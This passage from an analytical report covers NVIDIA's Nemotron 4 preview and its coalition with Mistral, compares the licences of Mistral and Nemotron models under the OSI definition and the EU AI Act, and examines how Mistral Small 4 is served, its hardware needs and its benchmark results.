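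One plausible sign of the coalition's involvement is that NVIDIA post-trained Ultra to work with harnesses from two members, LangChain's Deep Agents and Nous Research's Hermes Agent. But the harnesses are open software, so NVIDIA could have done this without outside help. It also trained Ultra for other harnesses, such as OpenHands, whose developers are not on its list of members. NVIDIA's technical post on Ultra describes the data and methods in detail and does not credit the coalition with any of them.

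There was more time to train Super VL, and the training was broader. Dotson reports reinforcement learning in 100 open environments, while NVIDIA's published collection had 55 in June. Prime Intellect joined in between, with thousands of environments to offer. That may explain part of the increase, but NVIDIA has not said where the additional environments came from.

It's unlikely that any of these models is the joint base under another name. NVIDIA tied the joint model to Nemotron 4, and in August it described Nemotron 3.5 as an extension of the previous generation. Super VL also has the same total and active parameter counts as March's Nemotron 3 Super, which suggests that NVIDIA developed it from that model.

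### The Nemotron 4 preview

The employees BNN Bloomberg cited in August said that final training was unfinished and that the model could be ready as early as late autumn. On 1 December NVIDIA gave early 2027 as the release date for Super and no dates for Ultra or Lightning. The model may have been delayed, or the employees may have meant the end of training, which would normally come some weeks before release.

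NVIDIA's main claim for Super is that a new architecture will let it "generate tokens 5x faster" with frontier accuracy. The summary of the announcement gives no baseline for the comparison. IT之家 reports an increase of up to five times in throughput on coding, mathematics and multilingual benchmarks, also without a baseline. Faisal writes that the comparison is with Super's predecessors, which is plausible, but doesn't specify which ones.

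How impressive a fivefold speedup would be depends largely on which predecessor is used for comparison. In October NVIDIA reported more than 600 output tokens a second for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Five times that would be more than 3,000, which would be remarkable for a model that can also handle difficult work. Nemotron 3 Super, from March, would be easier to beat.

NVIDIA has also used the number five rather often:

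- In 2024 it said that a NIM could generate tokens up to five times faster, in its post on Mistral NeMo.
- In March 2026 it claimed up to five times the throughput for Nemotron 3 Super, compared with the previous version.
- In June it claimed five times the throughput for Ultra, compared with other open models in its class.
- In October it claimed up to five times for Super VL, compared with other open models of similar size. The accompanying chart marks the gap with Inkling Small, from the coalition member Thinking Machines Lab.

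These speedups were measured against different models on different tasks, and "up to" means the best case, so multiplying them together would not show that Nemotron has become hundreds of times faster.

A fivefold rise in throughput also doesn't guarantee that any one answer arrives five times sooner. Throughput is the total number of tokens that a chip produces per second for all its users. A chip that serves 100 people at 20 tokens a second each has a throughput of 2,000. If it served one person at 200 tokens a second, that person would get tokens ten times as fast, but the throughput would fall to 200. Higher throughput mainly lowers the cost per token, which is valuable for agents that make thousands of calls to a model.

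NVIDIA also claimed "frontier accuracy" for Ultra in June, above a table of mixed results. Ultra came first at following instructions, with 82%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 54%, against 67% for Kimi K2.6, an open model from China. That was respectable for a model with little more than half as many parameters as Kimi, but a company that wanted the best open model for coding would have chosen Kimi.

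Nemotron 4 has no such table yet. Faisal notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed Super's parameter count, its training data, how much text it can take in at once, or detailed scores against rival open models. Outsiders can't run their own tests until they have the weights. So the fivefold speed is still NVIDIA's forecast rather than a result that customers should plan around.

Neither company has published anything to support the idea that the new architecture came from Mistral, though Mistral had offered to contribute one. NVIDIA regularly designs new architectures without Mistral, and Dotson also credited a new architecture for the speed of Super VL.

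### The base model and Mistral's credit

In August 2026, NVIDIA's list of its current models included neither Nemotron 4 nor a coalition base model, and there has been no sign of a separate release since. The base model probably exists by now, because NVIDIA could hardly plan to persuade companies to adopt Super in early 2027 without having finished most of the pretraining. For comparison, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August with post-training data that ran to May.

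NVIDIA's promise to share the joint model with "the open ecosystem" still stands, though the company never set a date. It could publish the base model alongside Super, as developers often do, or publish only the finished products and argue that they contain the joint model. The finished products would be a poor substitute for a company that wants to do its own post-training from the start, because it would first have to undo some of NVIDIA's post-training.

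NVIDIA does not appear to have called Mistral the model's co-developer since March. In October, Briski wrote about the coalition's contributions to Nemotron and named Mistral as one of three European partners, along with Black Forest Labs and H Company. The post accompanied a conference in Berlin, which would explain the choice of names. In December, NVIDIA again opened by thanking the coalition as a whole, and IT之家 listed Mistral first among the partners in Nemotron 4.

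These statements are good evidence that Mistral is still involved, but much weaker evidence that it built half of a base model. NVIDIA may prefer to thank everyone in a short announcement, or Mistral's part may have shrunk during the project, and the public record fits either explanation.

Nemotron 4 Super's model card, the technical description that comes with the weights, may settle part of this, because NVIDIA's cards list the developer. The card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning lists only "NVIDIA Corporation" (NVIDIA, 2026).

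## What the licences allow

NVIDIA promised in the founding release that the shared model would be "open sourced", but didn't name a licence. NVIDIA and Mistral have recently chosen quite different licences for their own models. Any cloud company could sell access to the shared model under terms like those NVIDIA now uses, but would have to ask Mistral first under the terms of Mistral's largest model.

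### Apache, OpenMDW and Mistral's own licence

Mistral released Small 4 under Apache 2.0, a 2004 licence written for ordinary software. NVIDIA uses OpenMDW-1.1 for its Nemotron 3.5 models. The name stands for "open model, data and weights", and the Linux Foundation designed the licence to cover everything in an AI release, including datasets and documentation, in one short text. Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026 under its own Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License.

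For most of October, nobody outside Mistral knew what that licence would contain. In *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, Franzen (2026) expected custom terms. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) pointed out that Mistral was advertising an "open-weight" model while its documentation listed the licence as "Coming soon". The documentation listed the previous model's licence as "Apache 2.0".

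The final text is a short adaptation of the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence, with an added condition for companies that sell access to models. Two close readings, Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) and 日本時事新聞's *仏ミストラル、最大AI「Mistral Large 4」の重みを公開 1兆パラメーター、商用利用も可* (2026), agree on the main terms.

| | Apache 2.0 (Small 4) | OpenMDW (Nemotron 3.5) | Mistral Ecosystem licence (Large 4) |
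|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Free | Free | Free, unless the company or an affiliate sells models as a service |
| Modification | Allowed, with a notice in changed files | Allowed | Allowed, including further training |
| Resale of the weights | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with the same exception as for commercial use |
| Selling hosted access | Allowed | Allowed | Requires a separate licence from Mistral |
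| Attribution | Copies must include the licence and existing notices | Copies must include the licence and existing notices | Copies must include the copyright and licence notice |
| Patents | Express licence from each contributor | Express permission | No clause reported, and the MIT licence has none |
| Termination | A user who sues over patents in the model loses the patent licence | A user who sues first over patents or copyright in the model loses all rights | No clause reported, but permission depends on meeting the conditions |
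| Revenue or user limit | None | None | None |

The OpenMDW column is based on version 1.0, from 2025. NVIDIA uses the later version 1.1, so a company that depends on a particular clause should check the licence file that comes with its model.

Patent terms matter because copyright permission lets a company copy the weights, but a patent can cover a method the model uses, such as a way of sending tokens to experts. Apache and OpenMDW address both copyright and patents. Under an MIT-style licence, a user would probably argue that permission to use and sell the model implies permission under Mistral's patents. That argument is reasonable, but a cautious bank would not want to test it in court. None of the three licences protects users from patents that outsiders hold.

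Mistral could have released Large 4 under a much stricter licence. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025) denies all rights to any company with global monthly revenue above $20 million, or $240 million a year. A large teaching hospital would need a separate agreement to use a model under those terms, but it can run Large 4 for free if it has the hardware.

Mistral replaced the revenue limit with a condition on what business the customer and its affiliates are in. As Cornelißen reads it, a company in a group that sells models as a service needs Mistral's permission for any commercial use. A carmaker could therefore need a licence to put Large 4 in its dashboards if a sister company sells models as a service. Both readings treat purely internal use as free.

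The previous flagship, Large 3, had none of these complications, because Mistral AI released the whole Mistral 3 family under Apache 2.0. NVIDIA's licensing has become less restrictive. Some earlier Nemotron models came under its own Open Model License, which, unlike OpenMDW, ended a user's rights if they removed safety guardrails without a suitable replacement.

Terms can also depend on where a customer gets the model. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, the page for Large 3 on its hosted service, puts use of the model under the NVIDIA Community Model License and mentions Apache only as additional information. For someone who downloads the weights from Mistral, only the Apache licence applies. Getting a copy of Large 4 from somebody else doesn't remove Mistral's condition. Unsloth AI's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, a version converted for other software, has the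 same licence label as the original.

The consultancy IntuitionLabs advises companies to check the licence for the exact version they plan to use. This is sensible with Mistral because it has also released models under a non-production licence that forbids commercial supply without a separate agreement.

### A software firm sells a fine-tuned model

Suppose a 30-person firm makes software for insurers. It fine-tunes a model on old claims, with permission, and wants to sell insurers access to the result as a hosted service, which it would run on rented chips.

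The firm can go ahead with Small 4. It owes Mistral no money and can keep its new weights secret. Apache's rules on notices apply when someone passes on a copy, and a customer who sends requests to a server never receives one. If an insurer later wants the model on its own machines, the firm must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files it changed. Apache doesn't grant trademark rights, so the firm can't sell the product as "Mistral Claims", though it can say truthfully that it built the product on Mistral Small 4.

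The firm can do the same with a Nemotron 3.5 model, but it would lose all right to use the model if it sued NVIDIA, claiming that the model infringed a patent the firm held on document processing. Under the Apache licence, it would lose only the patent licence, although that could be just as damaging if Mistral had a relevant patent.

With Large 4, the answer depends on what the firm lets its customers do. Mistral's condition covers services in which outsiders reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint and have "meaningful control" over its inputs, settings or training data. Three versions of the product come out differently:

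- An insurer uploads a claim, presses a button and gets a summary in a fixed format. The model is part of one product feature, so the firm needs no separate licence.
- An insurer gets an API key and can send the model any prompt it likes. The firm needs a commercial licence from Mistral before it starts selling.
- An insurer uses the claims software but can also type free-form questions into a chat box. This could go either way, because the licence doesn't define how much control is "meaningful". Cornelißen recommends asking Mistral before building anything like this.

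The firm should also be cautious about offering the API to even one customer, since it would then be selling models as a service and might need a licence for the summary button as well. It could avoid this by leaving the hosting to Mistral or another licensed company, because the condition doesn't cover software that only forwards requests to a model someone else runs.

The firm could sell an insurer a copy of the fine-tuned weights without asking Mistral, but it couldn't rent out general access to them.

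Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, would suit this firm better. According to Cornelißen, a hosting business needs an agreement with Moonshot only if its group has revenue above $20 million. Mistral's condition applies regardless of revenue. But unlike Mistral, Moonshot requires very large products to display the model's name.

The condition protects Mistral's sales. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for hosted access to Large 4. Without the condition, a cloud company that had cheap electricity and had paid nothing to train the model could offer it for less.

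NVIDIA has the opposite incentive, because hosting companies buy its chips. It also released the 2024 model it developed with Mistral under Apache 2.0. OpenMDW is therefore the best guess for the shared model's licence, and Apache 2.0 is the next most likely. A condition like the one on Large 4 would be surprising, though the two companies could release the base model and the finished Nemotron 4 models on different terms.

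### Training data and recipes

A licence covers only what the developer releases. A university could use the data and recipes that NVIDIA publishes with Nemotron to train a smaller model of its own, or search the data to check whether a Nemotron model was trained on a benchmark's questions.

Mistral publishes weights, often including the base model, and works with open projects such as vLLM on the software that runs them, but it keeps its training data private. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* lists the collection method for the training data as "Undisclosed". The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* found the model's base and post-trained weights but no information on the data used to train either.

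This doesn't seem to have changed much with Large 4. Mistral has disclosed that the training text covers more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU, and has promised a detailed technical report. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* advertises a "clear lineage from inception to release", which is mainly a claim about who trained the model and where. A newspaper can't tell from that whether Mistral used its archive.

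Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes terms that let Mistral use customers' data to maintain and improve its products. These terms generally exclude model training but allow it in certain cases. The report concludes that they give only partial information about the role of usage data in training.

### The definition of open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under it, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data. That information must be enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent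 system", as quoted by IntuitionLabs.

The developer doesn't have to release the data itself. Some free-software advocates consider this a serious weakness, because nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its data. The OSI replies that some data, such as medical records, can't lawfully be shared, and that a stricter rule would exclude any model trained on it. Mistral could meet the definition without releasing its dataset, as long as it described where the data came from and how it selected and filtered it, and listed any sources others could obtain.

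**Mistral Small 4** does not meet the OSI's definition of open source AI, although Mistral describes it as "fully open source". Its licence and weights qualify, but the required information about its training data is missing. When the OSI was testing the definition, it found that Mixtral, an earlier Mistral model, also failed to meet it.

**Mistral Large 4** fails the test for open source at an earlier step, because a hosting company has to ask permission. Mistral describes this model more carefully, as "open weight".

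The Nemotron 3.5 models come much closer. The licence lets people use them for any purpose, and NVIDIA publishes training software and data. But NVIDIA hasn't promised to publish all its data, so whether the models qualify depends on how well it describes the rest. It's hard to know whether a skilled team could build an equivalent model from those descriptions until one tries.

For the shared model to meet the definition, NVIDIA would also have to describe any private data from Mistral, and Mistral has not usually allowed that for its own models.

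Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused Mistral of "open-washing" for releasing Large 3 without its training data, and argued that outsiders can't properly evaluate such a model or check its legal compliance. That is partly right. The hospital could measure how well Small 4 drafts discharge letters without seeing the training data. But if the model scored well on a public benchmark, the hospital couldn't rule out that it had trained on the questions, and it would have to rely on Mistral's assurances about copyright.

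### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's choice of licence can also reduce its legal duties. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the European market have had to do four main things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

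Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act, mainly to extend deadlines for high-risk AI systems, but it did not propose changing the exemption for open models.

That exemption removes the first two duties if the developer uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Anyone can then examine the model directly, so formal documentation is less necessary. The other two duties remain because the weights reveal very little about whose text the model was trained on. Mistral must therefore still publish a summary of Small 4's training data. The Commission's template covers the main sources and the most heavily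 scraped websites, which is more than Mistral has usually volunteered but far less than the OSI's definition requires.

The licences for Small 4 and the Nemotron 3.5 models should qualify, but Large 4's probably doesn't. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 give examples of terms that disqualify a licence, including a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but Mistral would take a risk by relying on a different interpretation.

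The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk. Providers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft or tampering.

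Open weights help a customer understand a model, but they don't limit what a criminal does with it, and the developer can't recall them. 日本時事新聞 reports that Mistral, after monitoring the preview of Large 4, acknowledged that the model could make real cyberattacks easier and planned to update its safeguards over the following months. But someone who runs their own copy gets an update only by installing it, and an attacker has no reason to do so. Large 4 has probably crossed the threshold anyway, after about two months of training on roughly 4,000 chips.

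Whether Nemotron 4 crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations depends on the size of the model. If NVIDIA uses as much text as it did for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, pretraining would reach the threshold at about 64 billion active parameters. That is more than five times as many as Super VL has, so a Nemotron 4 Super of similar size would be well below the threshold. The largest Nemotron 4 model could easily exceed it. If that model has a trillion parameters and a tenth of them are active, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra, pretraining would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The legal count also includes post-training and the computing used to generate synthetic data, so these estimates are low.

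### Who answers for a model with two developers

The Act puts these duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model.

NVIDIA should be the provider of the finished Nemotron 4 models, because it owns the brand and will presumably publish the weights. Mistral wouldn't become the provider merely by designing part of the network.

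It is less certain who would count as the provider of the shared base model, particularly if NVIDIA and Mistral each release it under their own name. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model developed by a consortium is usually the coordinator, though it can be the consortium itself, and regulators should look at each case. NVIDIA runs the coalition, supplies the computing and announces the results, so it is the natural candidate here too. Mistral's position would change if it also released the base model as a Mistral product, because it would then be placing the model on the market under its own trademark.

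A company that only adapts the model has much less to worry about, because under the guidelines it normally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model like Super VL, a third would be about 6 × 10²³ operations, or six days on the 3,072 chips that trained Mistral NeMo. The insurance software firm would use a tiny fraction of that to fine-tune the model on a few thousand old claims.

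## Mistral Small 4 and the NVIDIA software that serves it

Mistral Small 4 is Mistral's own model, not a product of the coalition. On the page where it offers the model to customers, NVIDIA says it neither owns the model nor developed it. NVIDIA's known contribution was helping the finished model run well on NVIDIA chips and packaging it for companies that want to run it themselves. The joint base model has not been released yet, so Small 4 is the best current example of how the two companies work together.

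### One model in place of three

Mistral used to offer separate models for step-by-step reasoning (Magistral), coding agents (Devstral) and images (Pixtral). Small 4 combines them. It accepts text and images and replies in text.

Each token passes through four of the model's 128 experts and through one shared expert, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*. Mistral AI counts 6 billion active parameters, or 8 billion including the embedding and output layers. NVIDIA and vLLM give 6.5 billion.

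Its predecessor, Mistral Small 3, was a dense model with 24 billion parameters, so Small 4 does about a third as much arithmetic per token. That fits Mistral's claim that Small 4 can handle three times as many requests per second, though it also has five times as many parameters to keep in memory. Mistral also claims a 40% cut in the time needed to complete a request, but that figure comes from a different set-up, tuned for quick replies instead of total output, so customers shouldn't expect both gains at once.

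Small 4 can take in about 256,000 tokens at a time, or nearly 400 pages, though a model can miss things in a text that long. Mistral extends the limit from a base length of 8,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales how the model tracks each token's position. The settings would allow a million tokens, but Mistral recommends stopping at 256,000.

Users can also choose whether the model reasons before it answers. Mistral calls this option "configurable reasoning effort", and it has two settings, "none" and "high". Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, tested both at launch and reported the results in a post that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX reproduced. Small 4 scored 19 on the company's general index without reasoning and 27 with it, but reasoning raised its output from about 4 million tokens to 52 million. A hospital would probably turn reasoning off for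 discharge letters and on for a difficult question about a patient's medicines.

Mistral charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for hosted access. If a discharge letter takes 5,000 tokens of patient records and 600 tokens of output, a thousand letters cost about $1.11. Four H100s at $3 an hour each would cost $288 a day, enough for roughly 260,000 letters through Mistral's hosted service. Very few hospitals write that many in a day, so privacy is a much better reason than cost to run the model on site.

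### How much memory it needs

The memory needed for the weights depends on how precisely the software stores each parameter. Software usually runs a model on one, two, four or eight chips, and the last column of the table is based on those counts.

| Bits per parameter | Calculation | Memory for the weights | Chips that could hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 119 billion × 2 bytes | 238 GB | Four H100s, two H200s or two B200s |
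| 8 | 119 billion × 1 byte | 119 GB | Two H100s, one H200 or one B200 |
| 4 | 119 billion × ½ byte | 60 GB | One of any of these |

Mistral almost certainly meant single chips when it gave the minimum hardware as four "HGX H100", two "HGX H200" or one "DGX B200". Read literally, that minimum looks far too high next to the figures above, since an HGX is a board with four or eight chips and a DGX B200 is a machine with eight chips and about 1,440 GB of memory. vLLM lists two H200s or two B200s for the 8-bit version, and NVIDIA tested the model on one, two and four chips.

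On that reading, the minimum is 320 GB with H100s, 282 GB with H200s or about 180 GB with a B200. Any of these can hold the 8-bit weights and leave room for the intermediate results the model must store for every token of every request in progress. vLLM warns that two H200s can still run out of memory at the full context length, even though the weights leave about 160 GB free, and suggests halving the maximum length or using the 4-bit version. A hospital that wants to feed in a patient's whole history should therefore plan for more memory than the minimum.

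Everything on Mistral's list is NVIDIA hardware, but vLLM also lists two AMD MI300X chips for the 8-bit version.

Mistral AI distributes the weights in FP8, an 8-bit format, though the size of the download may suggest 16-bit weights. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, reported that the upload to Hugging Face took up 242 GB, almost exactly what 16-bit weights would need. The upload probably contains two 8-bit copies of about 121 GB each. That is about 2 GB more per copy than weights stored entirely at 8 bits would need, which is plausible because Mistral keeps a few parts, including the one that processes images, at 16 bits.

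Mistral AI's related model *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B* has the same arrangement. Its file list shows two full sets of weights under different names, each about 134 GB, which together account for the 267 GB total. Mistral's sample code for running Small 4 outside NVIDIA's container fetches only the files whose names begin with "model", which would make sense if Small 4 also had a second set. The hospital should need only one set.

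### From the weights to the customer

To run the model, the hospital needs serving software, which loads the weights, splits them across the chips and processes requests from many doctors together. Mistral recommends vLLM, a free, open-source program, and supports a similar one called SGLang.

Mistral credits "close collaboration with NVIDIA" for tuning both programs to run Small 4 efficiently. Much of that work concerns kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip, such as multiplying a block of numbers. A good kernel keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy rather than waiting for data. The improvements go into open software, so customers can benefit without buying anything from NVIDIA's software business, but a kernel written for an NVIDIA chip won't speed up an AMD one.

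At launch, Mistral had to supply its own patched version of vLLM because the official version had problems parsing the model's reasoning and tool calls. The vLLM project now recommends version 0.20.0 or later, which includes the fixes.

#### The 4-bit version

Mistral also offers the weights in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit number format. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, which is too few to represent a whole network accurately on a single scale. NVFP4 therefore gives each group of 16 neighbouring parameters its own scale, so groups of small values and groups of large ones can both use the full range. The scales bring the average to about 4.5 bits per parameter, or 67 GB for Small 4. Some parts of the model stay at higher precision.

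Mistral made the 4-bit version of Mistral Small 4 with the vLLM team and Red Hat, and thanked NVIDIA for its work on the kernels, according to GitCode's copy of the model's documentation, *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603-NVFP4*. Mistral recommends the 8-bit weights for the best accuracy and expects the 4-bit weights to do worse on long texts.

The 4-bit format helps most on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, because they can do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers. An older H100 has to convert the weights to a larger format first, so the 4-bit format reduces memory use but not the amount of arithmetic. vLLM's guide suggests a single B200 for this version if the customer accepts a shorter context.

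#### Guessing several tokens ahead

When only a few people are using a model, the chip spends much of each pass through the network fetching weights from memory, so it can check several tokens in nearly the time it takes to produce one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a small draft model predict the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. The main model keeps the predictions before the first mistake and replaces the mistaken one with the correct token.

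Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B Eagle* is such a draft model, and the suggested settings have it guess three tokens per pass. Mistral doesn't give an acceptance rate, but if each guess had a 70% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the average pass would yield 1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ tokens, or about 2.5. The speedup would be smaller than 2.5 times, because the draft model takes time to run and different tokens need different experts, so each pass has to fetch more weights. The technique doesn't require an NVIDIA chip.

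#### NIM and NeMo

NVIDIA's container, the NIM, is for customers who don't want to assemble all this themselves. The hospital gets a key from NVIDIA, logs in to NVIDIA's download service and starts the container with one command. The container is less than 12 GB when compressed, which is too small to include the model's weights, so it then downloads a version of the model suited to the machine. After that, the hospital's software sends requests to an address on the hospital's own network.

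NVIDIA names vLLM as the main engine for Small 4, so a hospital with capable engineers could run much the same software for free. The container adds convenience, security scans and access to NVIDIA's support. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small-4 119b-2603* (2026) dates the latest update 17 November, eight months after the launch, a good sign for anyone who has to keep a system running. NVIDIA's software licence covers the container, but the model's weights remain available under Apache 2.0.

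NeMo is for changing the model instead of running it. NVIDIA's *Mistral-Small-4* provides a ready-made recipe for fine-tuning the model on MedPix, a set of medical images with questions and answers. NVIDIA tested the recipe on 32 H100s. At 16 bytes per parameter, full training takes about 1.9 terabytes of memory, which is most of the 2.56 terabytes those chips have. Our hospital could use low-rank adaptation to teach the model its house style with far fewer chips.

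#### What works without NVIDIA

Mistral's documentation lists several ways to run the model outside NVIDIA's container, including llama.cpp, a free program that works on ordinary processors and on Apple and AMD chips. Users of llama.cpp need a converted copy of the weights, which Unsloth supplies. Mistral also recommends Axolotl, an open-source tool, for fine-tuning.

| Step | Who provides it | Does it need NVIDIA chips? |
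|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | Mistral | No |
| vLLM and SGLang | Open-source projects, with tuning by NVIDIA | No, but the NVIDIA-specific tuning helps only on its chips |
| NVFP4 weights | Mistral, with vLLM and Red Hat | The format is NVIDIA's, and the full benefit requires Blackwell |
| Speculative decoding | Mistral's draft model, run through vLLM | Not in principle |
| llama.cpp | Open-source project, with Unsloth's converted weights | No |
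| NIM | NVIDIA | Yes |
| NeMo recipe | NVIDIA | NVIDIA designed and tested it for its own chips |

A customer can therefore avoid NVIDIA altogether, but would have to do more of the work and would probably get slower answers. The easier options rely on NVIDIA even when they come from other companies. Dell's model catalogue, for example, lists four compatible server configurations for Small 4, all with NVIDIA H100s or H200s.

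### Mistral's tests and the independent ones

Mistral's main argument for Small 4 at launch was that it gave good answers without writing much. Mistral tested the model in reasoning mode and charted its accuracy and average output length on three benchmarks: AA-LCR (questions about long documents), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition).

Shorter outputs save customers money and time. Mistral reported that Small 4 scored 0.72 on AA-LCR with an average output of 1,600 characters. Alibaba's Qwen models used 5,800 to 6,100 characters for similar scores. On LiveCodeBench, Small 4 beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with 20% less output.

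The choice of rivals makes Small 4 look somewhat better than it is. VentureBeat noted that two Qwen models, one about the same size as Small 4, outperformed it on LiveCodeBench in Mistral's charts. Small 4's output on that test was 18,700 characters in reasoning mode, much longer than on AA-LCR, so its output is short only compared with that of models that write even more.

The AA-LCR result is harder to accept. Artificial Analysis created that benchmark and scored Small 4 at 44.7%, according to Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)*, which republished the company's data in April. That page has some obvious errors, including a score of 769% on another test, but its overall figure of 26.9 matches the 27 that Artificial Analysis announced. If 44.7% is right too, the gap of 27 percentage points is too large to be chance. Mistral may have used different prompts, a different marking method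 or several attempts per question. Its launch post doesn't give these details, so a customer who works with long documents should rely on the lower figure until they have run their own tests.

At launch, Artificial Analysis compared Small 4 with three open models of similar total size. Its index combined many tests into one score. GDPval-AA, one of the tests, covers practical office work and uses Elo ratings, as in chess. AA-Omniscience rewards correct answers to factual questions and penalises wrong ones, so a model can score below zero.

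| Model, in reasoning mode | Index | Output tokens for the whole index | GDPval-AA | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | 52 million | 871 | −30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 78 million | 962 | −50 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 36 | 110 million | 1021 | −42 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 42 | 91 million | 1130 | −40 |

Small 4 came last on the index by six points, but it beat Mistral Large 3, which has more than five times as many parameters and scored 23. Small 4 also had the best result on AA-Omniscience and could handle images, unlike gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super.

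The comparison with Nemotron 3 Super matters most because NVIDIA released that model only five days before Small 4. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) confirms Nemotron's score of 36, in the highest of its three reasoning modes. On the usual Elo scale, the 150-point difference on GDPval-AA means judges would prefer Nemotron's work about 70% of the time. Nemotron was also well ahead at following instructions (71.5% against 48.2%) and on long documents (60% against 44.7%), if the figures in Design for Online's *NVIDIA* and Dataconomy are accurate. Small 4 narrowly led in scientific programming (38% against 36%).

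Nemotron used much more computation to get that result. It has 12.7 billion active parameters to Small 4's 6.5 billion and wrote about twice as many tokens, so generating its answers took roughly four times as much arithmetic, not counting the work of reading the questions. Hosted access to Nemotron also costs more, at a median of $0.90 per million output tokens according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B*. At these prices, the output for the whole index would cost about $31 with Small 4 and $99 with Nemotron. Small 4 would be the sensible choice for simple, high-volume work that either model can do, but for a difficult task, a wrong answer usually costs more than the tokens.

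### Where Small 4 stands now

By late 2026 Small 4's score had fallen to 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4*. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced the tests, in June and again in the autumn, after newer models became much better. Version 5 of the index consists of nine evaluations, many of them long tasks for agents, such as changing the code of real software projects or working through a business problem with thousands of files. Raschka (2026) points out that scores from different versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

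Comparing scores within the current version is more useful. Small 4 matches the median of 4 for open models of similar size, although Artificial Analysis calls it below average, presumably because of rounding. gpt-oss-120b, which was six points ahead in March, now also scores 4. Small 4 probably hasn't caught up, because both models fail most of the tasks, which are too hard to separate weaker models. On an earlier version of the index, which still had some easier tests, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4* gave Small 4 a score of 20. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA has just released the first Nemotron 3.5 model* (2026) listed gpt-oss-120b at 24 and Nemotron 3 Super at 26 in August, so the three models were in the same order as at launch.

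Small 4 is still economical, taking 1.7 minutes and about 4 cents per task on the current index, compared with 6.4 minutes and 35 cents for gpt-oss-120b. But the low cost per attempt is of little use to customers with similar tasks, because the model will usually fail them. In November, Inkling 2 Mini, a new open-weight model from coalition member Thinking Machines Lab, scored 20 on the index.

The hospital needn't worry much about this, since writing a discharge letter is very different from doing a week of software engineering. It may care more that Artificial Analysis lists only Mistral itself as selling hosted access to Small 4. The licence would let any cloud company compete with Mistral on price, but none appears on the list eight months after the launch. Nemotron 3 Super has three providers, even though Artificial Analysis now marks it as deprecated and recommends Nemotron 3.5 Super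 VL instead.

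## Mistral's own data centres and Mistral Large 4

Mistral can train a large model without the coalition. In October 2026 it released Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model it trained on roughly 4,000 NVIDIA chips that it runs itself. It is also adding a lot more computing power, partly for its own models and partly to sell.

### Mistral Compute

Mistral Compute is the company's cloud service for training and running models. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft-backed Mistral launches European AI cloud to compete with AWS and Azure*, when Mistral launched the service in June 2025, it planned to run it on 18,000 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips, initially in a data centre in Essonne, south of Paris. Grace Blackwell systems combine NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics chips, which do most of the arithmetic, with its Grace processors. The first of these systems was the GB200, followed by the GB300.

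Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, gave the scarcity of chips as a practical reason for the move. DirectIndustry (2025) quoted him as saying that an order for a cluster of 64 "won't arrive on time for a small player". A company that orders thousands of chips presumably gets more attention, and it can rent out what it doesn't need.

According to the timeline in Mistral's *AI Cloud*, procurement began in April 2025. The first GB200s arrived that July and the first GB300s in December. The GB200s were running production workloads by February 2026, and Mistral took on its first outside customers in March, the month NVIDIA launched the coalition.

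### The sites

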